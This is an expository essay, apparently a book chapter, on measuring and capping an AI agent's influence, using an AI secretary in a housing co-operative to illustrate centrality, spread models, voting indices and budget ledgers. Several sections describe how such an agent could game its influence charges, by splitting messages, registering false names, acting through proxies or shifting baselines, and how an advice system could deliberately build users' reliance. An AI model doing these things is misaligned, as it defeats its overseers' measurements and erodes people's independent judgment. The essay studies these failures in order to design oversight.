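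*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) also found that averaging predicts a single round of discussion reasonably well but predicts the wrong final opinion. By contrast, *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that an average weighted by the agents' influence explained 74 per cent of the variation in the groups' answers, compared with 28 per cent for a plain average. Groups with a hub tended to follow it, so they drew on fewer independent opinions.

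The disagreement may come down to whether the underlying model already leans one way. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used a game in which agents only had to settle on a shared name, so no answer was better than another. A few agents that never changed their choice could sway the population, most easily from well-connected positions. An attacker wouldn't need to tamper with any other agent or with the messages. When the options are equally good, as with two possible dates for an assembly, limiting an agent's ties seems a reasonable precaution.

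Even then, it matters which model occupies the position. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models of different sizes from seven families on a task with no correct answer, and the larger models' opinions absorbed the others. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found that influence within a group of agents changes with the question. They studied three signs of influence that do not appear in a record of who is connected to whom: how confident an agent is, how confident the others think it is, and how far it agreed with them at the start.

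Another result counts against using betweenness in particular. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) took 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. This spoiled the group's final answer most often when every agent could communicate with every other, and the effect was up to 19 per cent smaller in a chain. In a fully connected group, no agent lies between any others, so every agent has a betweenness of 0. A cap on betweenness would therefore not have limited any agent in the network where a single agent did the most harm.

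*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) examines a star network in which the central agent consults its peers and then decides for the user. Social pressure and persuasive styles of argument from the peers could lead it to the wrong decision. The central agent has the highest centrality score, and its output prevails by design, but its peers may be influencing it more than it influences them. In the co-operative, the chair might likewise have the most ties but adopt whatever the secretary recommends.

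### Rankings on a social network for agents

Researchers have also computed centrality on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents write the posts, comments and replies. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) treats each comment as a tie from the commenter to the author of the post, and each reply as a tie from the replier to the commenter. Researchers can then compute degree, betweenness and PageRank from the public log, without access to any agent's model or instructions.

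In *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the agent with the highest PageRank, eudaemon_0, received comments from 423 other agents and commented on 401. Senator_Tommy ranked second, with comments from 288 agents, and commented on only 12. PageRank correlated at 0.80 with the number of agents commenting, and the paper concludes that this kind of popularity is the main driver of influence on the site. That conclusion is too strong, because PageRank and the number of commenters are both calculated from the same record of comments. A comment that mocks a post raises its author's PageRank as much as one that agrees with it, and neither shows that the commenter changed its behavior afterwards.

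An agent's centrality also depends on the period the network covers. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) built a separate network for each day and found no small group of agents that stayed influential. An operator that restricted agents based on their daily PageRank could therefore restrict one agent on Monday and a different one on Tuesday.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on reach. It directly tracked what agents believed in five networks of 18 to 42 agents, copied from Twitter. Reach alone didn't explain whose beliefs changed, and many belief changes didn't show in what the agents wrote. The study ran each case with only two random seeds, and it assigned agents' starting beliefs according to their position, so it can't fully separate the effects of starting beliefs from those of position.

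### A cap on the secretary's position

Centrality is easy to calculate. The co-operative needs only the secretary's message log, and it can calculate the score before the secretary writes its next letter. It does not have to run a trial or estimate what residents would otherwise have done. A high score can show that everyone depends on one channel, which would not be clear from the voting rule or a list of permissions.

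But the score describes the secretary's position, not its actions. If the secretary already writes to all 200 residents, another letter adds no tie and leaves its degree at 200, whether the letter is about bicycle storage or the loan. The co-operative could penalize each new contact, but that would limit how many people the secretary reaches, not what it does to them. Counting messages instead would again treat all letters alike.

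The score also changes when other people form ties. In the line, c loses three-quarters of its betweenness when a and e start writing to each other, though c has done nothing. A score can also rise this way. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) studies agents that choose their own contacts and finds that some types become more central than others as the network grows. A strict cap would penalise an agent for being popular. It would also need a separate limit for every network, since the secretary's betweenness of 21 is the maximum in a group of eight but would be trivial among 200 residents. *ValueFlow* (2026), which changes one agent's values and measures how far the change spreads, likewise warns against comparing its totals between layouts of different sizes.

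The main limitation of centrality is that it ignores the content of messages. A secretary has a betweenness of 21 whether it forwards every message word for word or leaves the treasurer's doubts out of every summary. ValueFlow's approach is more informative because it separates how readily the agents respond to one another from the effect of the layout. But it requires deliberately changing an agent and running the group again, which the co-operative can't do with its residents.

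Centrality scores are more useful for designing the network than for limiting the agent. If a resident also relays messages among the seven committee members, every pair has two equally short routes, and the secretary's betweenness falls from 21 to 10.5. The members can also compare two versions of the same message, which matters more than the lower score. Even if they send everything through the secretary because it answers faster, its score stays at 10.5 as long as the log still includes the resident's ties.

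## Influence-maximization models: expected spread as a charge

The secretary's centrality stays the same however many letters it sends. Models of how influence spreads can score each letter separately by estimating how many people it will eventually win over, including those who hear about it from a neighbour.

Computer scientists developed these models for marketing. Domingos and Richardson had asked which customers a company should give free samples so that their recommendations bring in the most other customers. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2015), which expands a 2003 conference paper, makes this question precise. The company can contact k people first, called seeds. The expected spread of a set of seeds, written σ, is the average number of people who end up adopting the product, including the seeds. The company wants the set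 of k seeds with the largest σ.

The budget in this problem limits the number of seeds, and the company wants as much spread as it can get. The co-operative could instead limit the spread. Whenever the secretary contacted a resident, the co-operative would deduct the number of people that the contact added to σ.

### How a message travels

The *independent cascade model* describes how something, such as the secretary's view that the co-operative should take out the loan, spreads in rounds. Someone who has just adopted it gets one chance to win over each contact who hasn't, and succeeds with a fixed probability for that pair. The process stops when a round produces no new adopters.

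Suppose the secretary convinces c, the middle member of the line a–b–c–d–e, and every attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. In the first round, c tries to convince b and d. In the second, b tries to convince a if c convinced b, and d tries to convince e if c convinced d, so a and e each adopt with probability 0.25. The expected spread is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Starting with b gives 2.375, and starting with a gives about 1.94.

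In the *linear threshold model*, each person gives every contact a weight and has a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. They adopt once the weights of the contacts who have adopted add up to at least their threshold. Suppose everyone on the line divides a total weight of 1 equally among their contacts, b's threshold is 0.4 and d's is 0.8. When c adopts, b adopts and d doesn't, because each gives c a weight of 0.5. In the next round a adopts, because b is a's only contact and has a weight of 1. Then the process stops, because d won't adopt unless e does first, and e's only contact is d.

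Averaged over all possible thresholds, b and c each have an expected spread of 3. The co-operative would therefore deduct 3 for contacting c under this model and 2.5 under the other, even though the network is the same.

Kempe and colleagues prove that delays don't change the final spread in either model, so the co-operative doesn't need to know how often neighbours meet to calculate it. But the assembly votes on a fixed date, and if there is time for only one round before then, c's expected spread in the cascade model is 2, not 2.5.

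### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

In both models, a contact adds less the more people the agent has already contacted. If T contains everyone in S and possibly others, then for any new seed v

σ(S with v) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T with v) − σ(T).

Mathematicians call this property submodularity. To see why the cascade model has it, imagine tossing all the coins before anyone speaks, so that it is already settled which attempts would succeed. A seed then wins over everyone it can reach through a chain of successful attempts. An extra seed adds only the people the earlier seeds miss, and having more earlier seeds can't increase that number. Since this holds for every result of the coin tosses, it also holds on average.

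Finding the best set of seeds is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. There are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten residents out of 200. Kempe and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm that picks the person with the largest expected spread, then the person who adds most to that spread, and so on.

The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best set. For two seeds on the line, it picks c and then a, for an expected spread of 3.5, but b and d together reach 3.75. It does always get at least 63 per cent of the best spread. Suppose the best k seeds would reach 100 people and the seeds chosen so far reach 40. Adding all k of the best seeds would close the gap of 60, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it alone. The greedy algorithm's next choice is at least as good as that one, so each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining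 gap. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best spread, which is less than 1/e, or about 0.37. In the cascade model, it is NP-hard to guarantee a larger share of the best spread.

This guarantee also helps check a limit on the number of letters. If the greedy algorithm finds ten letters that could reach 60 residents, no other ten could reach more than about 95. A co-operative that expected ten letters to reach only ten residents would know its limit was too loose.

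### Two contacts and one account

Suppose two residents, Uma and Victor, each talk to four neighbours and convince each one with probability 0.5. They have two of these neighbours in common, and none of the neighbours passes anything on. If the secretary convinces only Uma or only Victor, the expected spread is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

If it convinces both, four neighbours hear from only one of them, which adds 4 × 0.5 = 2. The two shared neighbours each adopt with probability 0.75, which adds 1.5. Counting Uma and Victor themselves, the expected spread is 2 + 2 + 1.5 = 5.5, so the co-operative deducts 3 for Uma and 2.5 for Victor. If the secretary contacts Victor first, the two charges swap, but the total stays 5.5. In any order, the charges in a single account add up to the expected spread of everyone the agent has contacted.

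This doesn't work with separate accounts. If the secretary contacts Uma and the bank's assistant contacts Victor, each account loses 3, for a total of 6, but the expected spread is only 5.5. As with the two agents that gave the same heating advice, charging each agent only for what it adds to the other's contact deducts too little (2.5 each, or 5 in total). Averaging what each agent adds over the two possible orders of contact gives 2.75 each, which is the right total.

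Separate accounts can also undercharge. Suppose each neighbour adopts only after two of their contacts have. Neither Uma nor Victor can convince anyone alone, so each account is charged 1, for the seed itself. Together they convince the two neighbours they share, so the spread is 4 but the total charge is only 2. Spread doesn't show diminishing returns here because the thresholds are fixed. The 63 per cent guarantee depends on random thresholds, and Kempe and colleagues show that with fixed ones, even finding a set of seeds close to the best is intractable.

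The co-operative would need to adapt the models before using them, because they assume that everyone it contacts adopts. The heating letter raised each resident's chance of signing by only 0.06. If Uma's signature leads to 3 contracts on average, including her own, a letter to her adds 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 contracts, three times its direct effect. The models also assume that nobody adopts without a seed, so this estimate is too high if some of her neighbours would have signed anyway.

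The models also stop counting influence on someone once they have adopted, so another letter to Uma adds nothing to the charge. If the co-operative counted everyone who had heard of the loan as an adopter, the secretary could mention the loan to all the residents in a dull notice, be charged once, and then lobby them at no further charge. To prevent this, the co-operative would have to count only people who support the loan as adopters, and treat each new argument as a separate message.

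Kempe and colleagues allow a weight for each person, because some adopters matter more than others. If a company sells textbooks, for example, a teacher's weight could be the number of students they have. In the co-operative, a resident who casts proxies for three neighbours could have a weight of four.

### Calculating the charge by sampling

Chen, Wang and Wang (2010), in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks*, proved that calculating the expected spread exactly is intractable, even for a given set of seeds. Their proof adds one person to the network, who hears only from a resident t and always adopts if t does. The expected spread rises by exactly the probability that the message reaches t. A fast way to calculate spread would therefore also be a fast way to calculate the probability that two points in a network are connected when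 each link may fail, which was already known to be intractable. With 600 one-way ties in the building, there are 2^600 combinations of successful and failed attempts to add up.

The co-operative can estimate the spread by simulating the cascade many times. This was slow on large networks in 2010. According to Chen, Wang and Wang, a server needed hours to pick 50 seeds in a network of 15,000 people.

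*Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues, 2012) gives a faster method that works backwards. It picks a person at random and traces the ties in reverse, tossing a coin for each, to find the group of people whose adoption would have led to that person's. It repeats this many times, then estimates a seed's expected spread as the share of these groups that contain the seed, multiplied by the number of people.

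Suppose the co-operative draws 10,000 such groups, and Uma is in 150 of them, or 1.5 per cent. Her charge is then 1.5 per cent of the 200 residents, which is 3. To find the charge for Victor, the co-operative discards the groups that contain Uma and counts the remaining ones that contain him. If there are 125, his charge is 2.5. These estimates will usually be within half a resident of the true figure, and drawing more groups would make them more accurate.

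Borgs and colleagues draw all their groups at the start and reuse them for every choice of seed, so they need more groups when there are more seeds. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) explains why. A sample that is accurate for one set of seeds may be badly wrong for another, and a network of n people has around n^k sets of k seeds. An algorithm that searches these sets will tend to find ones whose spread the sample overestimates.

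A secretary that chose its contacts by their charge would favour the opposite error, as it would with letters. The co-operative should therefore draw new groups after the secretary has committed to a contact.

Seddighin's method also draws new samples as it goes, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, regardless of the number of seeds. According to Seddighin, Zhang obtained the same result in parallel by working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. A platform with millions of users could feasibly calculate charges this way. An agent with the network data could also feasibly use the method to find the most effective people to contact.

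### Friends who would have agreed anyway

The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities used in it. Estimating them from how often people do what their friends have done can overstate influence, because friends are often similar to begin with, a tendency called homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then gain weight because of their injuries, and it looks as though one has influenced the other. Friends may also act alike because they share surroundings. Two neighbours on the same cold staircase may both sign a heating contract without having discussed it.

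Suppose half the residents have small children, and half of those sign the contract. Of the other residents, one in ten signs. Everyone's closest friend belongs to the same group, and nobody influences anybody. Among residents whose friend has signed, 43 per cent sign, compared with 24 per cent of those whose friend hasn't. A co-operative that took the difference as the chance of persuading a friend would estimate it at 0.19, when the true chance is 0.

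An error of that size can make the charge meaningless. Suppose each resident talks to six others, few residents have contacts in common, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A seed wins over 6p people on average, and each of them wins over another 5p, so the expected spread is about

1 + 6p/(1 − 5p)

as long as 5p is below 1. If p is 0.10, the spread is 2.2. At 0.15 it is 4.6, and at 0.18 it is 11.8. Above 0.20, each new adopter wins over more than one other person on average, so a single letter may reach much of the building.

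Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that a larger dataset doesn't solve this problem. Records of who knows whom and who did what generally can't separate influence between friends, friendship between similar people, and the effect of people's own traits. Separating them takes strong assumptions about how people influence one another, or a record of every trait that matters. Shalizi and Thomas also show that a difference between the two directions of a friendship doesn't prove influence. Some researchers had hoped it would, because if Ruth names Tom as a friend and he doesn't name her, he should influence her more than she influences him.

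The co-operative can also make the opposite mistake and charge the secretary too little. Shalizi and Thomas show that simple imitation can make people's choices line up with their lasting traits, even when the traits have nothing to do with the choice. If the secretary persuades one family and the idea spreads among their friends, who are also families, the loan will look like something families naturally want.

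### Seeding trials in villages

Researchers can avoid the confusion by choosing the seeds themselves and randomly assigning which villages get which kind. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) did this in 200 villages in Malawi. Two farmers in each village learned pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. In a quarter of the villages, the government's agricultural advisers picked the two farmers as they normally would. In the others, the researchers picked them using a model of how the technique might spread.

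One of these models assumed *simple contagion*, in which most farmers adopt after hearing from one informed person. It usually picked one central farmer and one on the edge of the network. Another assumed *complex contagion*, in which most farmers need to hear from two informed people, and it usually picked two central farmers. The last also assumed complex contagion but used the distance between houses instead of a map of friendships, and it picked two farmers who weren't very central.

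| How the two farmers were chosen | Villages where anyone else had adopted by year 3 |
|---|---|
| Advisers' usual choice | 54% |
| Simple contagion | 73% |
| Complex contagion | 85% |
| Complex contagion, using distance between houses | 73% |

The choice of seeds clearly affected whether the technique spread at all, but its effect on how many farmers adopted it is less certain. By year 3, about 11 per cent had adopted it in the villages with two central seeds, compared with 7.5 per cent in the villages where the advisers had chosen the seeds, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

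In nearly half of the villages where the advisers chose whom to train, nobody else adopted the technique in three years. This would be surprising under simple contagion, where one informed contact is enough, because almost everyone has some tie to the rest of the village. Beaman and colleagues estimated that farmers talked enough for the technique to have spread that way. Farmers who knew both trained farmers were also more likely to learn and adopt the technique than those who knew one. Beaman and colleagues think this points to complex contagion, though they say it is hard to rule out other reasons why central seeds help.

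If they are right, the fixed-threshold version of the Uma and Victor example is the realistic one for decisions like these, and separate accounts will undercharge agents that lobby the same group of friends. The trial also casts doubt on the assumption that seeds always adopt, since only 30 per cent of the trained farmers used pit planting themselves in the first year, even though they were offered a small gift for doing so.

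*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) describes a larger trial with 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras. The researchers gave selected households 22 months of advice on the health of mothers and babies, and varied the share of households that received it from none to all. In some villages they chose households at random, and in others they picked random households and gave the advice to one friend of each.

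The second method works because people's friends have more friends than they do, on average. On the committee's line, the five members have an average of 1.6 contacts, but a random contact of a random member has an average of 1.8. Choosing friends this way finds more central people without mapping the network. Airoldi and Christakis found that it let them reach a given level of adoption in the village by advising fewer households. The advice also affected friends of friends of the people who received it.

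Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and things that were easy to adopt spread more easily than difficult ones. Of the 117 outcomes the researchers measured, 18 showed a significant effect on households that hadn't received the advice. The co-operative therefore couldn't use a single probability for each pair of neighbours, because news that the lift is broken will spread much further than a decision to sign a heating contract.

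The Honduran method also weakens a possible safeguard, which is to deny the secretary access to the network data. The secretary could still reach well-connected residents by asking residents to name someone they talk to and writing to that person instead.

### A few more letters

Beaman and colleagues cite earlier work by Banerjee and others on loans and immunisation in India, which also found that central people spread things faster. Beaman and colleagues note that informing central people can work better than informing everyone. This suggests that the co-operative could limit the secretary by forbidding it to contact the best-connected residents.

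*Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In the independent cascade model, on many kinds of random network, either randomly chosen seeds reach more people than the best-chosen seeds once a few extra are added, or even the best-chosen seeds reach few people. A 2018 draft by Akbarpour and colleagues even compares random seeds with those chosen by an imaginary planner who knows in advance which conversations will succeed.

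They illustrate the result with a star network. Suppose the committee's chair talks to all 199 other residents, who talk only to her, and each conversation succeeds with probability 0.5. If the secretary convinces the chair, the expected spread is 100.5. The table shows what happens if the co-operative forbids the secretary to contact the chair and the secretary writes to other residents instead.

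| Other residents convinced | Expected spread | Charge for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 76.6 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 102.0 | 2.0 |

The secretary does better with six letters than if it had written to the chair. The chair is influential because she has many contacts, and the secretary can reach her through them. Forbidding it to contact her therefore achieves almost nothing, whereas a budget of 60 for the spread would stop it after the first letter.

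The first row also shows a weakness of any charge based on an average. Half the time the chair isn't convinced and the spread is 1, and otherwise it is about 101. The average is 51, so the secretary could stay within a budget of 60 and still win over half the building. To prevent that, the co-operative should charge for a spread that the message is unlikely to exceed, which it can estimate from the same simulations.

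Akbarpour and colleagues point out that central people matter much more when the aim is to stop something from spreading, as with vaccination. If the chair agreed not to pass on anything that came from the secretary, even indirectly, six letters would reach only the six residents and possibly the chair. A rule about what central residents pass on would limit the secretary far more than a rule about whom it may write to, but the first rule would restrict people instead of the agent.

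Beaman and colleagues say the result about extra seeds requires that one contact is enough to convince someone, that people talk often, and that there is plenty of time. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the result describes averages over random networks, not every network, and covers only messages that reach a sizeable share of the people.

When people need to hear from several contacts, random seeds do much worse. In simulations, *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) finds that random seeding achieves about 50 per cent of the best possible spread, compared with about 80 per cent for a method that uses the network's structure. In such cases, restricting the secretary's choice of contacts would make a real difference. For decisions such as the loan, stopping the secretary from lobbying several members of the same circle of friends would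 probably help more than putting the chair off limits.

### Spread among AI agents

An operator can estimate these probabilities much more easily for a group of AI agents than for residents, because it can test each pair by changing one agent and rerunning the group, as ValueFlow does. In a village, each pair would need its own trial.

Homophily is an even bigger problem among agents, though, because many of them are copies of the same model. In the bitcoin discussions in Yazici and colleagues' experiment, the model's own leanings probably moved the agents, but a log would look like a cascade, with one agent after another changing its position after hearing from the others. The operator can check for this by running the same agents without letting them communicate. Any change that still happens isn't influence, and the operator shouldn't deduct it from any agent's budget.

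Counting adopters is also hard, because agents' beliefs can change without any sign in what they write. An operator that counted only the agents who repeated a claim would miss some adopters, and would have to question the agents to find them.

The cascade model also unrealistically allows only one attempt per contact. If an agent sends another 80 messages, as in the bitcoin discussions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of changing the recipient's mind, together they have a 98 per cent chance. With probabilities that high, almost any seed reaches the whole group. If the operator deducts only what each agent adds to the spread, the first agent to raise a topic is charged for nearly everyone, and agents that join in later are charged almost nothing. An agent that understood this would wait for another to speak first.

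## Adding the charges up and keeping the reading accurate

An operator that wanted one budget for everything its agent does would have to count votes, letters, permissions and network positions together. The table compares the measures on the six tests for a limit on influence.

| Test | Dahl's M | Voting power indices | Principal authority | Centrality | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
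| Attribution | Fails when two agents give the same advice | Good for a single voter | Good for listed outcomes | Describes position, not effects | Can mistake similarity for influence |
| Timing | Estimate only | Before the vote | Before the action | Before the action | Estimate only |
| Baseline | Someone must choose it | Assumes how the others vote | Not needed | Not needed | Assumes nobody adopts unprompted |
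| Additivity | Within one account | No | No | No | Within one account |
| Common unit | One for each response | Votes only | Listed outcomes only | Differs between networks | One for each message |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak | Weak against copies | Weak against extra agents | Weak | Weak against repeated messages |

The measures that give a firm reading before the agent acts describe what it holds, such as votes, permissions or contacts. Acting doesn't use these up. M and expected spread do give each action its own charge, but the co-operative can only estimate them.

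### Power that always adds up to one

Riker compared five formal definitions of power in 1964 and found that they disagree about whether power always exists. Shapley and Shubik define it as a voter's chance of settling the result. Every vote has a result, so the voters' chances always add up to one, and power always exists. If one voter loses power, others must gain it.

In the company where Ruth holds 50 votes, Tom 49 and the AI secretary 1, their Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Suppose the shareholders distrust the secretary and take away its vote. If a simple majority is enough, Ruth's 50 of the remaining 99 votes let her decide alone, so her index rises to 1 and Tom's falls to 0. If the statutes still require 51 votes, Ruth and Tom need each other, and each has an index of 1/2. Either way, the secretary's sixth goes to someone else, and with a simple majority Ruth gains Tom's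 sixth as well.

Dahl's M has no fixed total. In Riker's example, three people have equal chances of influencing a result and no chance of influencing one another. Each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3, but M is 0 for every pair. If instead Tom does whatever Ruth asks, Ines does whatever Tom asks, and Ruth does whatever Ines asks, M is 1 in each of the three relationships. A secretary that stops writing letters lowers the total influence on residents, and nobody else's M has to rise.

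The co-operative can budget M because each letter adds to a total that could have stayed at zero. A Shapley–Shubik index only measures how a fixed amount of power is divided, so if an agent's index is capped, it matters who receives the power it gives up, particularly if the next largest voter is another company's agent.

Riker preferred definitions like Shapley and Shubik's because he thought Dahl's definition described recipes for getting someone to act, which leave much of the result unexplained. That is a good reason for a political scientist to prefer the index. But a recipe is enough for the co-operative, which wants to know what changes if its secretary acts.

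### A week's ledger

Suppose the secretary has taken Ines's seat on the three-member roofing committee. In one week, it sends the heating letter, votes on the roofer, and convinces Uma and Victor that the co-operative should take out the loan.

| Day | Action | Measure | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Heating letter to 200 residents | M, added over residents | 12 contracts |
| Wednesday | One of three votes on the roofer | Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 of the voting power |
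| Friday | Talks to Uma and Victor about the loan | Expected spread | 5.5 supporters |

These numbers add up to 17.8, but they are in different units, so the total has no clear meaning. Wednesday's entry also depends on the choice of index. The Banzhaf index for the same seat is 1/2, or 1/3 if the co-operative normalises it so that the three members' indices add up to one. To get a meaningful total, the co-operative has to decide how much each unit matters. The next table compares the totals under three sets of weights with a weekly budget of 50.

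| Weights | Letter | Vote | Loan talks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts as 1 | 12 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| A roofing decision counts as 200, one for each resident | 12 | 66.7 | 5.5 | 84.2 |
| A loan supporter counts as 10, because the debt lasts for decades | 12 | 0.3 | 55 | 67.3 |

Each set of weights gives a different action the largest charge. The secretary is well within its budget under the first set and over budget under the other two.

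None of the theories supplies the weights. Dahl thought there was no valid way to combine power over different people and different acts, and the voting indices treat every motion alike. *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority*, an unsigned proposal for managing the risks of delegating to AI systems, includes a "power budget". It defines an agent's power over resources as a weighted sum and says money should have a high weight because it converts into other resources, but it doesn't give values for any of the weights.

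Regulators do add up unlike things. Countries reporting under the Paris Agreement count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the warming each causes over 100 years. Over 20 years, the figure would be 84. The weight depends on how many years of warming people care about, even though physics describes both gases, and the co-operative has no physics to base its weights on.

The company that sells the secretary knows most about how it behaves, but would gain from low weights. A regulator could set weights for decisions that are similar everywhere, such as borrowing, but could hardly do so for bicycle racks. The residents are the best choice because they live with the results. A committee member could privately ask each resident how many swayed heating contracts would worry them as much as one swayed roofing decision, and use the middle answer so that a few extreme replies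 have little effect. If the middle answers were 40 contracts for a roofing decision and 2 for a loan supporter, the week's total charge would be 12 + 13.3 + 11, or 36.3.

The secretary writes most of what residents read, so it could influence these answers too. The committee should therefore settle the weights before any motion comes up, and keep them for a year. If the weight for some kind of decision, such as roofing, is too low, an agent that gets results within its budget will end up making more of its changes through decisions of that kind.

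### How a reading falls while the influence stays

An agent can also lower the entries themselves, for example by splitting an action into smaller ones. If the secretary replaces the heating letter with six short notes that each add one point to the chance of signing, a trial needs about 30 times as many people to detect the effect of one note as to detect the effect of the letter.

Voters can also split their votes between names. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) describes three voters with 2 votes each and a rule that a motion needs 5 of the 6 votes to pass. All three have to agree, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If the third voter is an agent that registers under two names with 1 vote each, each name has an index of 1/12, and together they have 1/6, half the original reading. But the agent still has a veto, because a motion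 that both names vote against can get only 4 votes.

The effect of a split depends on how many votes a motion needs. If the same motion needs all 6 votes, the two names score 1/4 each and the combined reading rises to 1/2. If it needs 4, the total stays at 1/3. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a voter's combined reading, but can reduce it by a factor that grows with the number of voters. They add that such splits are almost impossible to detect where people can join anonymously, as on the internet. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that, however the big voters in a body split, their combined Shapley–Shubik index can't exceed twice their share of the votes, while the Banzhaf index has no such limit.

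Banks have a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report. Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986. Banks must also add up one person's cash transactions in a day, so deposits that total more than $10,000 are reported even if nobody can prove why they were split. The co-operative could likewise measure the combined effect of everything the secretary sends about one subject.

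An agent can also act through others. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, had a spending limit of £7 million. The Electoral Commission found in 2018 that it had worked to a common plan with a smaller group, BeLeave, which spent more than £675,000. Counting that money put Vote Leave about £449,000 over the limit. Similarly, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* that people can lower their centrality in a network without compromising the influence that models of spread assign to them.

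Changing the baseline can also lower the charge. Under a United Nations scheme, chemical plants earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. Some plants produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it, and the European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013. In the co-operative, the secretary could tell the heating company that residents are interested, and the company might then send out its own leaflets. If the leaflets raise the chance of signing from 4 to 13 per cent, the charge for a letter from the secretary that raises it to 16 per cent is 6 contracts. Without the tip, the charge for a letter with the same final effect would have been 24.

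### Advice that agrees with the reader

The hardest case to detect is advice that people would have followed anyway. M is zero for such advice, but it can still teach people to rely on the adviser. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice. He writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done without it. Each message changes ε:

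new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades.

Suppose the resident in flat 14 doesn't rely on the secretary at first. Every week the secretary recommends what she already meant to do, with η = 0.05 and no fading. After a year, ε is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 0.93. All 52 messages had an M of zero, so the secretary has used none of its budget. If she would have voted against the loan, a single letter recommending it now changes her vote with probability 0.93.

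A test on the day the co-operative installs the secretary can't rule this out, because the messages change ε. In Oberman's example, the system gets approval for each message. A message that builds reliance gets 0.1 less than the most helpful answer, but later approval rises with ε. If the system values each round 5 per cent less than the one before, its best policy never builds reliance when it forgets the person after 15 rounds, but does when it forgets after 16. Wiping the system's memory often enough therefore removes the incentive, though a trusting user may still rely on it heavily within one session.

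An outside cap on ε limits how much a person can lose from now on. In the same example, with the same discounting, Oberman's general bound limits her loss to a fifth of everything she could have achieved alone if the cap is 0.01. If the cap is 0.05, the bound equals everything she could have achieved alone, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is cautious, since the actual loss in his simplest example is only ε. Neither a cap nor a memory wipe reverses decisions people have already made on the system's advice or stops their skills from fading through disuse.

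These results come from a model in which people either follow advice or ignore it, whereas real readers also use advice to make plans of their own. But the co-operative could estimate ε by asking a few randomly chosen residents what they intend to do before the secretary writes to them, and by sometimes having a person send them different advice in the secretary's name. Residents would have to agree to this beforehand.

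### What human institutions limit

Lawmakers and companies have limited influence for a long time, usually by counting something simpler.

| Rule | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nestlé's articles of association | Votes one shareholder may cast, including proxies | 5% of the share capital |
| British general election of 2024 | A party's campaign spending | £54,010 for each constituency it contested |
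| Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 | A television company's average audience share over a year | 30% |
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 |

The figures have different effects. Those for Nestlé and the British election are ceilings. A party that contested all 632 seats in Great Britain could spend about £34.1 million in the year before the vote. In Germany, a company with a 30 per cent audience share is presumed to have a dominant influence on opinion, and it may not acquire further channels. A platform may grow past the Digital Services Act figure, but it must then assess the risks it creates for society and pay for an independent audit every year.

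Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the European market. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold for it. Separately, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

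These rules count money, votes or people reached, so nobody has to choose a baseline or find out whether a person changed her mind. Several also address attempts to avoid a limit by splitting money or votes among linked parties. Nestlé counts linked shareholders as one. In British elections, groups that campaign together under a common plan must each count all of their joint spending. Counting the same spending more than once would overstate influence in a ledger, but it removes the advantage of dividing a campaign among several accounts.

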